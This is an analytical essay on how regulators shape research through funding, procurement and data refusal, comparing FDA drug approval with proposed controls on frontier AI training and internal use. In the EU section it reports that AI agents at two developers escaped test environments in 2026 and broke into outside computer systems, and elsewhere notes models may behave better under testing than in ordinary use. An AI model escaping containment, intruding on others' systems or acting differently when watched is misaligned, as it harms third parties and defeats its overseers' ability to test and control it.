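Funding rules are also easy to reverse. The Congressional Research Service notes that institutions had prepared for a policy on risky pathogen research that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Trump ordered its replacement on 5 May. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the replacement's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota.

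### What the US government buys from AI developers

The leading AI developers depend on customers and investors for their money, so their position is closer to Biogen's than to Harvard's. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Even if OpenAI received the full amount in a single year, it would be 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Government sales have probably grown since, but OpenAI would need about $5 billion a year in federal business to make up a tenth of its revenue.

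A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 tested how much pressure a government can apply as a customer. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving those that relied on them six months to phase them out, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

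The government could switch suppliers, but Anthropic did not change its terms under the threat of losing the contract. The dispute was over how the military could use a finished model, and the government wanted fewer restrictions. A safety condition on training would face the same problem, because a developer that dislikes it can give up the contract.

The Pentagon's other threat was much more dangerous to Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are military contractors, so a ban that broad could have stopped its training runs. The formal designation that followed was narrower and covered the use of Claude in military contracts. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the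 government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

The government came closest to affecting training when it threatened Anthropic's suppliers, which have far more federal business to lose than Anthropic does. In effect, it was trying to make cloud providers gatekeepers without a law that gave them that role. The court fight suggests that such threats are an unreliable basis for regulation, and companies could reasonably fear that officials would use them to punish critics.

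Ordinary procurement terms apply to the product. For example, an order that Trump signed in July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer may be able to comply by changing the instructions it gives a finished model, without retraining it.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work, the news site The Record reported. Moonshot and other Chinese developers have no federal contracts to lose, so the ban would mainly affect which models American contractors use. If it covered only the contract work itself, a contractor could use an American model for its federal customers and a cheaper Chinese one for everyone else, much as universities kept separate equipment for stem cell research.

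A government could instead copy the NIH Guidelines and require every developer that sells to it to follow safety rules in all training runs, including those for models not offered to the government. Developers would have to certify compliance, and employees could sue under the False Claims Act if the certification was false. This might work on companies that value federal business for its prestige or because banks and hospitals take it as a sign of quality. But a developer could avoid these rules by not selling to the government, and the developers most inclined to take risks might be the first to do so.

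### Public computers, investors, lenders and insurers

Governments also pay for computers that scientists can use for AI research, and they can attach any conditions to that access. These computers are too small to matter to a frontier developer. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public AI computer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's class. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the whole machine would need almost a year and a half for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, during which no other scientist could use it. Conditions on public computers can set standards for academic researchers, as NIH grants do, but companies with their own data centres don't need to apply for access.

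Investors supply far more money than governments do, and a developer that needs to keep raising billions of dollars must listen to them. But they usually want faster progress. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, investors and most of the staff pressed the board to reinstate him, and he returned within five days.

A regulator can sometimes add its own conditions when a developer needs permission to take investors' money. OpenAI began as a charity, so its 2025 reorganisation needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. In return for not objecting, they obtained safety commitments, including a committee with the power to halt the release of a model. This lever depended on OpenAI's unusual history, since a developer founded as an ordinary company would not have needed their consent. Halting a release also comes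 too late to prevent a dangerous training run.

Lenders have become more important as developers and their partners borrow to build data centres. They care mainly about being repaid, so they respond quickly to legal risk, as the reported loan suspensions after the remote-access rule suggest. Banks can therefore make an existing rule more effective, but they have little reason to set their own rules on the safety of a training run, because its safety may never affect whether the borrower repays.

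Insurers have a better reason to care about accidents because they pay for them. US law requires owners of large nuclear reactors to carry liability insurance, and the insurers send their own engineers to inspect the plants. No comparable law requires a developer to insure a training run, so a developer that can't buy insurance can train without it. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers wanted to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, and that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, which is small compared with the claims it might face.

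A legislature could require insurance for training runs above a certain size, and an insurer's refusal to cover a run would then work much like the refusal of a licence. But insurers would have to set prices with almost no record of past accidents, and the worst disasters could cost far more than any policy would pay. An insurer liable for only the first billion dollars of damage has little reason to worry about losses above that amount.

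## Regulators that refuse data from improper research

Biotechnology companies that took no NIH money still needed FDA approval before they could sell a drug. The FDA bases its decisions on data from the company's own studies, and it can refuse data from a study that broke the agency's rules. A company that hopes to sell a drug in ten years therefore has to run today's experiments by those rules, even if no inspector comes until long after the experiments end.

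### The American path from laboratory to sale

The modern rules date from 1962. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit safety data before selling a new drug, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Drugs that doctors were only testing were largely exempt. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the drug company Merrell for better evidence on thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and never let it onto the market. But Merrell had used the exemption to give more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, many of whom kept poor records of who took them.

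In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which require a company to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug and to show in well-controlled trials that the drug works. The amendments also gave the agency much more power over those trials.

That power comes from a federal law that forbids companies to ship an unapproved drug between states. A company that wants to test one on people must therefore apply for an exemption by filing an investigational new drug application (IND). It sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details, trial plan and the doctors' qualifications, and may begin the trial if it hears nothing within 30 days. A company could once start selling a drug if the FDA did not respond, but it now needs the agency's approval.

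During those 30 days or at any later time, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays or suspends the trial, without going to court first. It may do so if the risk to participants is unreasonable, the doctors are unqualified, or the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. FDA staff who reviewed about 1,400 applications from 2013 found that roughly 9% had led to a hold.

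Companies and doctors must keep records of drug trials and let FDA inspectors examine them. The agency can disqualify a doctor who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false data. That doctor can no longer receive experimental drugs, and the FDA re-examines every application that used the doctor's results. If the remaining evidence is too weak, the agency can refuse approval or withdraw it.

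The FDA can also influence trials in countries where it has no legal authority. A company may run a trial abroad without an IND, but the FDA will count the results only if the trial met accepted standards, including review by an independent ethics committee, and inspectors can check the data. This rule matters only to companies that want the FDA to accept their results. In 2016 the American company Rational Vaccines gave about 20 people a live herpes vaccine on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, with no oversight from the FDA or an ethics committee. The company could not use that trial to win American approval, but the prospect of refusal did not stop it from running the trial.

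The earliest research is also exempt, because the FDA's laboratory rules don't cover exploratory studies, in which scientists are still finding out whether a substance might be useful. A company can make and discard thousands of molecules without telling anyone. The rules start to apply when it runs a study whose results it means to submit.

### Why a company obeys

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces much of the agency's influence to its position as gatekeeper. Because companies need its approval, they adopt its ideas about what a good trial looks like. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a paper on proposals to copy the agency for AI, defines "approval regulation" as required testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. The veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would and to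 follow the regulator's methods closely. Most of the cost comes from the experiments and very little from the decision.

Carpenter and Ezell add that even a rich company has to stay on good terms with the agency. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because patents expire, so future profits depend on a steady supply of approvals. A company that cheats on one drug can expect the agency to review its next one more slowly and with more suspicion.

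A simple formula captures the incentive. Let V be the value that depends on approval, c the cost of following the rules, and q the chance that a breach leads to refusal. A company that complies expects V − c. A company that cheats saves the cost but keeps the value only if it avoids refusal, so it expects (1 − q)V. Compliance pays when V − c is greater than (1 − q)V, which simplifies to:

q × V > c

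Suppose that following the rules costs a company $20 million, that approval is worth $500 million, and that a breach has a 10% chance of leading to refusal. Cheating then carries an expected loss of $50 million to save $20 million, so the company complies. If approval is worth only $100 million, the expected loss falls to $10 million and cheating pays. The regulator could respond with more inspections, but only up to a point:

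| Value that depends on approval | Chance of refusal needed to make a $20 million rule worth obeying |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $100 million | 20% |
| $20 million | 100% |
| $5 million | No chance is high enough |

As V approaches zero, so does the expected loss from cheating. The lever already fails once V drops below c, because a company would then rather lose the approval than pay for compliance, even if the regulator caught every breach.

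V is also smaller at the start of research than the eventual sales suggest, because only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. A drug that would be worth $5 billion after approval is therefore worth about $500 million in the formula when the trials begin. Refusal may also cost the company less than V, because if it can repeat the study properly, it loses only the price of the new study and the profits it would have made during the delay. But the formula leaves out fines, prison and the damage to later applications, which make cheating less attractive.

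### Industrial Bio-Test

Until the mid-1970s, q was close to zero for animal studies. According to RQA's *Development in the 1970s*, a history by a professional body for research quality, regulators mostly accepted safety reports without question.

Many of those reports came from Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Northbrook, Illinois. Joseph Calandra, a professor at Northwestern University, founded it in 1953, and it became the country's largest private testing laboratory. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies for drug, chemical and pesticide companies, or between 35% and 40% of the tests done in private American laboratories.

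In 1976 the FDA sent an inspector to the laboratory. Monsanto, one of the laboratory's biggest customers, calls the visit routine in its briefing *Testing fraud* (2005), but RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* says inconsistencies in the safety data prompted it. The inspector found incomplete data, invented records and animals living in unhealthy conditions. Staff called one room "the Swamp" because a faulty watering system kept soaking the cages. So many rats died and rotted there that technicians had an abbreviation for "too badly decomposed".

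Auditors then reviewed 867 of the laboratory's longer studies and judged 618, or 71%, invalid. They concentrated on studies that mattered for approvals, so the figure may not hold for all 22,000. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticides, privately put the share of worthless data at about 80%, according to Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an article by critics of the agency.

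In 1981 a federal grand jury indicted Calandra and three colleagues for mail fraud, wire fraud and making false statements (*United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois). As in the case over Thomas Butler's plague samples, prosecutors charged offences that documents could prove. In 1983 a jury convicted the three colleagues, but the judge declared a mistrial for Calandra because he was ill. Rosner and Markowitz (2023), who studied the affair through previously secret company documents, note that employees of both the laboratory and Monsanto went to prison.

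Regulators found it harder to decide what to do about products already on sale. Common Dreams accuses the EPA of protecting the industry because it did not order new tests of every affected chemical and withdraw the approvals. The EPA did order an audit of the pesticide studies, and Monsanto says it repeated all the studies on its weedkiller Roundup after the audit found some of them invalid. Withdrawing every approval at once would have punished farmers and manufacturers who had done nothing wrong, and removed many products that were probably safe, though nobody could know which. Refusing a new application causes much less disruption, so companies have more reason to fear it.

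The FDA found similar problems at other laboratories. In December 1978 it issued rules on good laboratory practice, which took effect in June 1979. Each study needs a written plan and a single director who is responsible for it. A separate quality unit has to inspect the work, and the laboratory must keep the original records so that someone can later compare them with the report. Most importantly for enforcement, the FDA will not consider a study if the laboratory refuses to let inspectors in, which makes the report useless to the customer who paid for it.

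The EPA (1983) adopted consistent rules for pesticides and toxic chemicals five years later. The rules did not end fraud. In the early 1990s the owner of Craven Laboratories, a Texas company, went to prison for faking tests of pesticide residues in food. But inspectors now had records to check, and a laboratory with no original data could no longer assume nobody would ask for it.

### Copied data from three Chinese laboratories

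The FDA has recently refused data from laboratories abroad. Medical device makers often pay outside laboratories to test whether a material irritates or poisons living tissue. In September 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to two such laboratories in China, Mid-Link in Tianjin and one at Soochow University. In 2025 it began rejecting all data from both, and in June 2026 it did the same with a third, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou.

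The FDA (2026) set out its case against the Suzhou laboratory in a 51-page letter. An implausible number of guinea pig weights matched those in the laboratory's other reports. In some studies, every mouse gained weight at every weighing. Rabbit studies of different device parts had identical tissue results, and some handwritten observation sheets were photocopies. Inspectors had also found guinea pigs without food or water.

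The Suzhou laboratory blamed inadequate training and a pathologist who had since resigned. It supported its reply with some documents from the Soochow laboratory, whose data the FDA was already rejecting. The FDA concluded that it had no reason to trust anything the Suzhou laboratory had produced, and said it would reject all of its studies until the laboratory fixed the problems.

Each device maker saw mainly its own report, so a single customer might never have noticed the copying. The FDA received reports from many customers and could compare them. Sending all applications to one regulator therefore raises q without extra inspections. But the process was slow. The refusal came 17 months after inspectors recorded their findings in January 2025.

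The FDA cannot close a laboratory in Suzhou, but it can refuse the laboratory's data, which makes its reports worthless to anyone who wants to sell in the United States. Refusal also hurts the laboratory's customers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *Addressing Data Integrity Challenges in Medical Device Submissions* (2025) that the decision on Mid-Link affected every applicant that relied on its data, and some of them presumably did not know anything was wrong. The FDA admits in its *Notifications on Data Integrity* that bad data may delay useful devices and disrupt supplies. It tells manufacturers to vet their laboratories and verify the results themselves, which in effect makes customers responsible for screening out unreliable laboratories.

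Some members of Congress want the FDA to refuse data because of where it comes from. The House Appropriations Committee's report on the agency's 2027 budget would bar it from considering clinical data from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in support of applications to begin trials. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) explains that report language does not have the force of law, though agencies generally follow it. Such a rule might serve security or trade policy, but it would weaken the incentive to do honest work, because a Chinese clinic that followed every FDA standard would have its data refused just like one that made up its patients.

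### Refusing data because of how people were treated

In the cases so far, the regulator refused data because it might be wrong. A regulator can also refuse accurate data because the experiment was unethical. Doing so comes closer to controlling the research itself.

The EPA adopted a rule of this kind in 2006, after companies had paid volunteers to swallow small doses of pesticides. When the agency sets a safe level from animal tests, it usually divides the dose by ten in case people are more sensitive than animals. A company with a good human study could ask the EPA to drop that factor and so permit higher residues on food. Companies had more reason to pay for such studies after 1996, when Congress added another tenfold margin to protect children.

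In 2005 Congress stopped the EPA from using these studies until it had written a rule. The rule forbids companies to deliberately expose children or pregnant women in research for the agency, and the EPA will not rely on such studies if it receives them. Studies on other adults must meet ethical standards, and a board of outside experts reviews them. For studies done before the rule, the EPA considers whether they were fundamentally unethical or fell well short of the standards of their time. It tightened the rule in 2013 to settle a lawsuit by environmental and other groups.

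The one exception is that the EPA may use data from an unethical study if the data is crucial to justifying a stricter limit that protects public health. A company that runs such a study therefore risks a stricter limit on its pesticide, with no chance that the results will count in the pesticide's favour. The exception also means that officials don't have to ignore evidence that a chemical is dangerous.

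Refusing the data works because the company ran the study to influence the regulator. Dosing volunteers with a pesticide has little other commercial use. An experiment with other commercial value, such as one that reveals a trade secret or a better manufacturing method, would still be worth doing if the EPA ignored it.

### After approval

The formula predicts that companies will become less careful once they have what they wanted, and there is some evidence that they do. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company does further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments and had submitted another eight studies for review. Some of the rest may have been slow for good reasons, such as a shortage of patients, so the review doesn't show that the companies were stalling.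 But a drug company that took five years to finish a trial it needed for approval would be losing sales the whole time.

The duty to publish trial results has the same weakness, since missing a publication deadline seldom threatens a drug's approval. In March 2026 the FDA contacted more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials whose required results appeared to be missing from a public register. Newberger and colleagues caution that the gaps may reflect poor administration more than concealment.

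### Embryo editing, where approval is impossible

The most extreme case is editing the genes of a human embryo that will become a baby, which no American company can get approval to do. Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause in its yearly spending bills to stop the FDA from considering trials of embryos with heritable genetic changes. Advisory Board (2019), a health-care research firm, reported that the clause also covers "three-parent" IVF, which combines the parents' DNA with a little from a donor egg.

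The clause disables the 30-day rule, which normally lets a company begin its trial if the FDA stays silent. The agency cannot spend money on receiving such an application, and the exemption cannot take effect, so the company cannot gain permission by waiting. The House version of the 2027 bill keeps the clause, according to Newberger and colleagues. Congress has to renew the clause each year, so it could lapse without being repealed.

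The rule binds private companies as much as universities, because nobody may start a trial without the exemption. It does not cover laboratory work, so scientists in the United States who use no federal money can edit embryos, subject to state law, as long as they do not start a pregnancy. In Britain, they would need a licence even to keep the embryos. In June 2026, a team at Columbia University, with a co-author from the DNA-testing company Nucleus Genomics, reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, in human embryos. The team said its method avoided the large deletions and chromosome damage caused by earlier methods (Brown, 2026, *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*).

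The FDA has little influence over how companies do such work. Because it can't receive their applications, it can't reward careful experiments with approval or put a trial on hold. In the formula, V is zero while the clause lasts, unless a company thinks the law might change. If the company sees a 5% chance that Congress will drop the clause, and approval would then be worth $1 billion, V is $50 million, which is enough to justify some care with records and ethics.

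Several start-ups were making roughly that bet in 2025. NPR (2025) reported in August that Cathy Tie's company, then called Manhattan Project, was the first to announce plans for gene-edited babies, and that she promised to work "in the light". The company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, lobbied to revise the clause but closed within months after a conflict between its founders. In March 2026 Tie launched another company, Origin Genomics, which said it would operate only in the United States and under independent ethics oversight. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin was testing its method on cells in New York by September.

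Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal bar, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, an article by the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing. These laws let some patients use unapproved treatments, but most cover only treatments that have already passed a first trial in people. The route looks doubtful because the federal bar prevents that trial.

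Other companies considered going abroad. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up, might begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. One of its founders spoke publicly only of gene-editing trials on adults there. The company shut down in late 2025, before any such trial, and an extract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes its closure and that of Manhattan Genomics to money problems and internal conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco company that raised about $30 million, was considering the United Arab Emirates. Undark's April 2026 survey of the field, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, describes these plans but no resulting pregnancy.

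John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, moved only the last step abroad. He created a three-parent embryo in his New York laboratory and had it transferred to the mother in Mexico. A boy was born in April 2016. The transfer took place before the budget clause existed, but Zhang had no FDA exemption for it. In August 2017, more than a year after the birth, the agency wrote to him to stop marketing the technique.

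The small market makes a move abroad more tempting. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples who would almost certainly pass the disease on to every embryo. Other couples at risk can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Even at $1 million each, a dozen births would bring in only $12 million a year, which would hardly pay for the trials.

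Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that the real demand was for enhancement, such as taller or more intelligent children. He suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought a well-funded group could probably do it within 12 to 24 months. Scientists doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes. But a clinic abroad could promise enhancement to customers willing to travel without seeking FDA approval, so the FDA would have no application to reject.

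## Approval before release of AI models, and the gap left by internal use

The FDA can influence a drug trial because the company will later need its approval to sell the drug. An AI developer in the United States needs nobody's approval to release a model, although several bills would give the government some power to stop a release. Supporters of stronger rules often propose an "FDA for AI". Such an agency could influence training only if the developer wants to release the model, and a developer can gain a great deal from a model it uses only internally.

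### What an FDA for AI would need

Carpenter and Ezell found some conditions that favour approval regulation for AI. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a few large companies may continue to dominate, and a regulator can supervise a few companies. The companies that supply computing power may also notice a very large training run that a developer has not reported. A regulator's power to veto a release would also give developers a reason to test more, as it does drug companies.

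The FDA also gained its powers over time. A 1906 law let the federal government remove bad drugs from the market, but the power to block them before sale came decades later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. European drug regulators were long more lenient than the FDA, but they moved towards its standards without causing it to lower them. This is mildly encouraging for a country that fears strict rules would drive away its AI industry.

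AI models are harder to review before release than drugs. A drug reviewer knows roughly what to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a familiar danger, with standard measurements and enough patients to estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how likely a model is to help with a terrorist attack or escape its developer's control. Testers can try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), but only in ways somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which did not allow for a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

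Drug regulators often accept a stand-in for the result they care about. They may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. A score on a test of hacking skill could serve the same purpose for AI, but somebody would first have to learn which scores go with real harm. Cancer researchers can compare tumour shrinkage with survival in thousands of patients, but the worst AI accidents will hopefully never be common enough for a similar comparison.

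Models are also easy to change and copy. A pill stays the same after approval, but developers and their customers keep training a model further or connecting it to new tools, and either can make it more dangerous. The agency would have too many trivial updates to review if every change needed a new application, but if few changes did, it might approve the original and never see the dangerous version. With an open-weight model, it might not even know who had made the changes.

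The last obstacle is that a model can do harm before anyone applies for approval. A drug that fails in trials is little danger to anyone, because it mostly sits on a shelf. But a developer can use a model before releasing it, and thieves can steal the model and use it too. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come earlier, before a large training run, before some kinds of later modification, or before a company may operate a large data centre.

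They conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, mainly because testing rules would be hard to enforce and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They hope governments can learn from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports, but admit that this is a poor plan if the first serious accident cannot be undone. Approval would also require a large staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no government has anything like that for AI.

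### What European law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can release general-purpose models without prior approval, but they have duties that begin before release and can face penalties afterward.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP or the developer learns that it will. The Act's preamble notes that developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before the training run ends. According to Lexis+, a legal information service, the Commission's guidance counts notification among the duties that relate to the development stage.

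The developer must also keep technical documents that describe how it trained and tested the model, where the data came from, and how much computing and energy the training used. For models above the threshold, it must add its evaluation results and any adversarial testing. The Commission's AI Office can request all of this. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

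These record-keeping duties are the part of the Act most like the FDA's rules on data. A developer that hopes to sell in Europe next year needs to keep records of this year's training, because they are hard to reconstruct later. But the Act doesn't require the developer to wait for an official to read them before selling.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly OpenAI's current rate, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, and losing the European market could cost much more.

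### The dispute over research

The first big test of these powers concerns events inside laboratories. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

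On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (both reported in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not cover the two incidents. One of its articles exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market or into service, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the law extends that far.

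Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads the exemption as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, a company that deploys a finished model internally has left the research stage and comes under the Act. But Apollo Research acknowledges a difficulty with general-purpose models. For these, the Act applies to companies "placing" models "on the market" and does not add "putting into service", which would more naturally cover internal use. The preamble also says the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

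The Commission's position therefore looks strongest for a model that a developer later sells in Europe, because the duty to assess its risks can reasonably include what went wrong while the developer was building it, and weakest for a model that never leaves the company. If the Commission wins on models sold in Europe, any developer who wants European customers will have to take care during training too. Otherwise, the Act will require little beyond paperwork before release.

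### American promises and bills

The United States has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites developers to submit advanced models for government cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. A draft had proposed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the period shrank after industry objections. In August a group of Democratic senators complained that the administration's reviews were unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026).

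On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control. A developer should monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole system.

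The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies earlier in development than most of the bills, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them might face a complaint of deceiving consumers, but that would enforce a safety rule only indirectly.

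A July bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, for testing at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that the NSA could give advice but could not block the release, even if testing was unfinished. The minimum fine for withholding access would be $100,000 for each day the model was on sale, which is less than a thousandth of OpenAI's daily revenue of about $137 million.

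Another Warner bill would have required access 45 days before release, but a Republican objection blocked it in the Senate. On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would not give up on the bill.

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would not require routine approval either. The very largest developers would have to retain an independent, government-licensed assessor who could access their records at any time. An assessor who found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary.

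The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

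This is the only one of the federal bills whose published terms clearly let officials stop a company from using its own model. However, the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. An emergency order could not apply to those models, however capable they were. The official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

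The bill does better on reporting, since a developer would have to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment, and objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on very large dangers. Several other proposals would require only reporting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier House draft would have made large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use, much as recent state laws do.

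In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would also have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and by 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

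Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under it, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

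| Measure | When it applies | Who decides | Cost of refusing to comply | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice during training, most other duties from sale | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the European market | In force |
| June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days before release | The developer | None | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Training and deployment | The developer, its auditors and its board | No legal penalty | Signed 29 September |
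| Warner's bills | 21 or 45 days before release | The developer, after NSA advice under the July bill | At least $100,000 a day under the July bill | Later bill blocked in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use or release, once a catastrophe is imminent | Commerce Secretary, with court review | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and possible prosecution | Introduced 23 July |
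| Senate draft | Release | Government, with court review | Not settled | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Anthropic's draft | Once a catastrophe is imminent | A court | An order blocking the model | Under revision after the leak |

At the end of November Amodei was still setting out what a federal law should contain.

None of the American proposals includes the most powerful feature of drug approval, which is that the company has to prove its drug is safe and effective. If the evidence on a new drug is poor, the drug stays off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, poor evidence would favour the developer, because the government would have to show that the danger is imminent. There is so little agreement on how to measure the danger that the burden of proof could decide most cases. An agency might block nearly every model if developers had to prove safety, but might never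 block one if it had to prove imminent catastrophe itself.

### What a developer gains without approval

Under the compliance formula, a drug company obeys when the chance of being refused approval, multiplied by V, the value that depends on approval, exceeds the cost of obeying. Nearly all of a drug's value is in V because an unapproved drug earns almost nothing. An AI model can be useful from the day it is finished, even if it has not been released, so less of its value may depend on approval.

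Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to its developer, and following the training rules would cost $500 million, mostly in lost time. If all of the value comes from sales, a 5% chance of being refused approval for breaking the rules is enough to make the developer comply. If $9 billion comes from using the model inside the company, only $1 billion depends on approval, and the chance of refusal has to be 50%. If the developer never plans to release the model, none of its value depends on approval, and the threat of refusal gives the developer no reason to comply.

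Developers do use their models this way. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, saying then that its staff had already been using the model for programming, sales and customer support. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms. AlphaEvolve had found a way to schedule work in Google's data centres that recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and Google had used the method for over a year before announcing it. The system had also cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These are modest gains from a system that is now old, but they are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, and Google got them without having to sell AlphaEvolve to anyone.

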